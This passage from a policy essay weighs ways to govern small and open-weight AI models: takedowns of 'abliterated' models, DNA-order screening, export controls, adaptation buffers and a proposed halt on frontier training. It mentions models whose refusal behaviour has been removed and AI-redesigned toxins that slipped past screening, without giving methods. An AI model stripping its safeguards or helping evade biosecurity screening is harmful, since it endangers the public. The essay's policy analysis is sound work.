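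Governments could also regulate the sites where people share models. CBS News found over 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which means someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Taking these models down would deter casual users more than determined ones. Civitai's ban on models of real people is the closest thing to a test of such removals. Two months after the ban, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. A rule for one site therefore does little unless it also covers the others, and even then people can send each other the files directly.

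### Checks on physical materials

Someone planning a biological attack needs physical materials, whichever model gave the advice. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This protects against attackers who use small models, frontier models or no AI at all. DNA companies and makers of benchtop DNA printers have to do this screening, and governments have to require it of the careless ones.

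The evidence on screening is mixed. In 2024, MIT researchers reported that 36 of 38 companies had filled their test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In a 2025 study in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Screening can therefore keep up with AI design fairly well, but only at companies that use it properly.

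Sytsma (2026) gives a general argument for such measures in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. In his model, falling costs give more people a reason to acquire an AI ability, so a government trying to contain it has more people to watch every year. But the other things an attacker needs may stay scarce even after the AI model becomes cheap.

Fraud has such a bottleneck because the money has to pass through a bank. British banks may hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours, which gives a parent time to call the daughter whose voice a criminal has cloned. Other harms, such as false political posts, have no such bottleneck because posting requires only an account.

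### Export controls

Export controls work on closed models because the developer can still cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards.

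No one could do that with an open-weight model. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain. A January 2025 US rule restricted exports of the weights of powerful closed models and exempted open ones, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The government withdrew the rule that May. Just Security objects that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check each user's identity, and would do little about domestic misuse.

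China may try it anyway. In October 2026 two ministries published a draft that would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, but four have passed the second. Developers could stay under the second by building slightly smaller models. The draft also exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. Exports of open-source AI could get automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over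 key tech* (2026), so the rule might change little.

Other parts of the draft depend on what a system can do, so they could cover quite small systems that a compute threshold would miss. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists a ban on exporting AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code. But the draft would also restrict some programs that protect people by detecting AI-made images or helping to prevent telephone fraud.

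The more important effect on ordinary small models would be indirect, because their developers would have less to copy if fewer large models became public. Similarly, Anthropic wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation because it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chip supply would otherwise allow.

Anthropic also wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. The exemption would need a fixed standard. If "less capable" means less capable than the frontier, a small model that in two years reaches a level of capability that is dangerous today would go untested. A US order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to advanced models, though HSF Kramer (2026) doubts that it is truly voluntary, because it is backed by the threat of export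 controls.

### Using the delay to prepare

In 2025 Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when an ability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. She argued that trying to stop an ability from spreading requires increasingly intrusive controls as it gets cheaper, and that governments should use the buffer to make society more resilient. Pilz and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their model of falling costs.

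Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such preparation could include measures that make a harmful use less likely, stop it from doing damage, or repair the damage afterwards. Against voice-cloning fraud, these might be criminal penalties, a delay on suspicious payments, and refunds, none of which depend on knowing which model the criminal used. British banks have had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud since October 2024, up to £85,000.

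Whether the buffer is long enough depends on how fast the defence can move. Suppose that a frontier model can find a new kind of software flaw, and that defenders start using it at once to repair their programs. If half of the remaining faulty machines get the repair every h months, the share still open to attack after t months is:

2^(−t/h)

The table compares well-kept machines, with h = 2, and neglected ones, with h = 12. The two rates are illustrative, but the delays are current estimates. The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's overall assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported in the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

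| Months after the frontier model | Who might have the ability | Well-kept machines still open | Neglected machines still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Users of the best open-weight model, on the shortest estimate | 25% | 79% |
| 8 | Users of a leading open-weight model, on a longer estimate | 6% | 63% |
| 12 | Owners of a gaming card, at the long end of Epoch AI's range | 2% | 50% |
| 22 | Owners of a gaming card, if Osman is right | 0.05% | 28% |

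Months are therefore enough time for a company with a good security team, but not for the hospital with old software, which would benefit much more from someone to install the patches than from another four months. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so machines whose owners delay installing it may be in more danger after its release than before.

The outlook for biology looks worse. Dario Amodei, who wrote Anthropic's statement, thinks a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even if it went as well as the US programme to develop Covid vaccines. If he is right, a buffer of 4 to 22 months would be far too short for a defence that began only once models had that ability. The useful preparation for biology is therefore what governments do before the buffer starts, such as DNA screening and stockpiling protective equipment.

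The buffer also shrinks if defenders get the frontier model late. Anthropic chose which defenders got Claude Mythos Preview early, but the government chose who got Mythos 5. Two weeks after the June order, the Commerce Department allowed access for a list of "trusted partners", including large US companies and government agencies (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Such a list can easily omit the volunteers who maintain a popular program, or a foreign bank that uses the same software as an American one. A longer list would protect more people but would also give more people a chance to misuse the model or leak what it finds.

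### Halting frontier training

Some people would rather lengthen the buffer by halting frontier development. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime based on the international agreement that Barnett and others at MIRI have proposed. States would prohibit training runs above a compute limit, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the limit less effective.

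Barnett favors acting on training largely because a finished model can run on so few chips. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model and it got out, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett thinks it would be far easier never to train such a model.

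People could still use existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous, and some small or narrow training runs below the limit could continue. MIRI's proposal would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those above 10²², and let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored data centres. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The chip limit would therefore also hinder anyone who ignored the training limit.

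A halt would slow the transfer of abilities from frontier models to small ones, because companies would publish no new frontier weights and there would be no stronger models to train small ones with. Small models could still approach the level of today's best models, which would remain in use for training them. Voice cloning, image abuse and price-setting programs would continue as before. A halt would also stop defenders from getting stronger models, although it would give them more time with the ones they have.

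Better algorithms would wear the limit down. Suppose that the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year. A run at the limit would then match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, after this many years:

ln(5 × 10²⁶ ÷ limit) ÷ ln g

| Fall in compute needed each year (g) | Years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Years for a run of 10²² FLOP |
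|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6-fold | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The last row is probably too pessimistic about abilities beyond today's frontier, since the highest rates measure how fast developers catch up with existing models, and a halt would leave them no new frontier models to catch up with. The whole table is too optimistic in another respect, because Kimi K2.5 has already beaten Grok 4 with only about six times the compute at which the proposed ban begins.

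Barnett therefore thinks that a halt of more than a few months would need restrictions on research as well. Inspectors might interview the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier. These interviews would fail if the researchers moved to a state that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems took over the research. He thinks continued algorithmic progress would be almost impossible to reverse. He also expects control through computing power to fail altogether if a single consumer graphics card could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

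Checking compliance would be slow to arrange. Ansari reports an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become common. At a sixfold yearly gain, the limit would have lost much of its value by then. Inspectors could start sooner by checking electricity use and cloud companies' billing records. Software can already recognise AI training in a data centre with 95% accuracy, but researchers have tested it only on customers who were not trying to hide it.

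### The case against regulating small systems

In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best US models. The release led some US officials to consider restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives in full. By 3 August, over 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Ollama.

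Their economic argument applies especially to small models. A business can keep expensive frontier models for the hardest problems and run cheap, specialised ones for everything else, on its own machines and without depending on one supplier. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that outsiders can find faults in an open model and improve its safeguards, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

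Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, as The State of AI points out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign. It too has money at stake, since its revenue comes from closed models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, agreed with much of the letter and denied ever having wanted a ban on open-weight models. He disputed the claim that wide access must help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Neither side wants to require licenses for ordinary small models.

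Cost is one good reason not to apply the same testing and paperwork requirements to small models. If compliance cost $100,000 per model, it would add 0.14% to a $70 million training run and 20% to a $500,000 one. A student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend could not pay it. Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the means to build a frontier model, and that if American developers stopped publishing open models, users would turn to Chinese ones.

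The surveillance needed for enforcement is a stronger objection. A regulator can visit a data centre, but to limit what people run at home it would have to inspect private computers or make manufacturers do so. Even Barnett, who wants strict control of large training runs, thinks monitoring small clusters might be prohibitively difficult. Requiring a licence to publish weights could also face a legal obstacle in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any licensing system to include free speech protections in case they do.

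These objections apply to rules on owning, running or publishing a model. They are much weaker against a duty to take down intimate images or against order checks by DNA companies, because neither requires anyone to inspect a person's computer. Rules on models could also stop short of a ban. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks before release. That is a reasonable demand of Alibaba or Meta, but it seems harder to impose on the thousands of people who modify their models and upload the results under false names.
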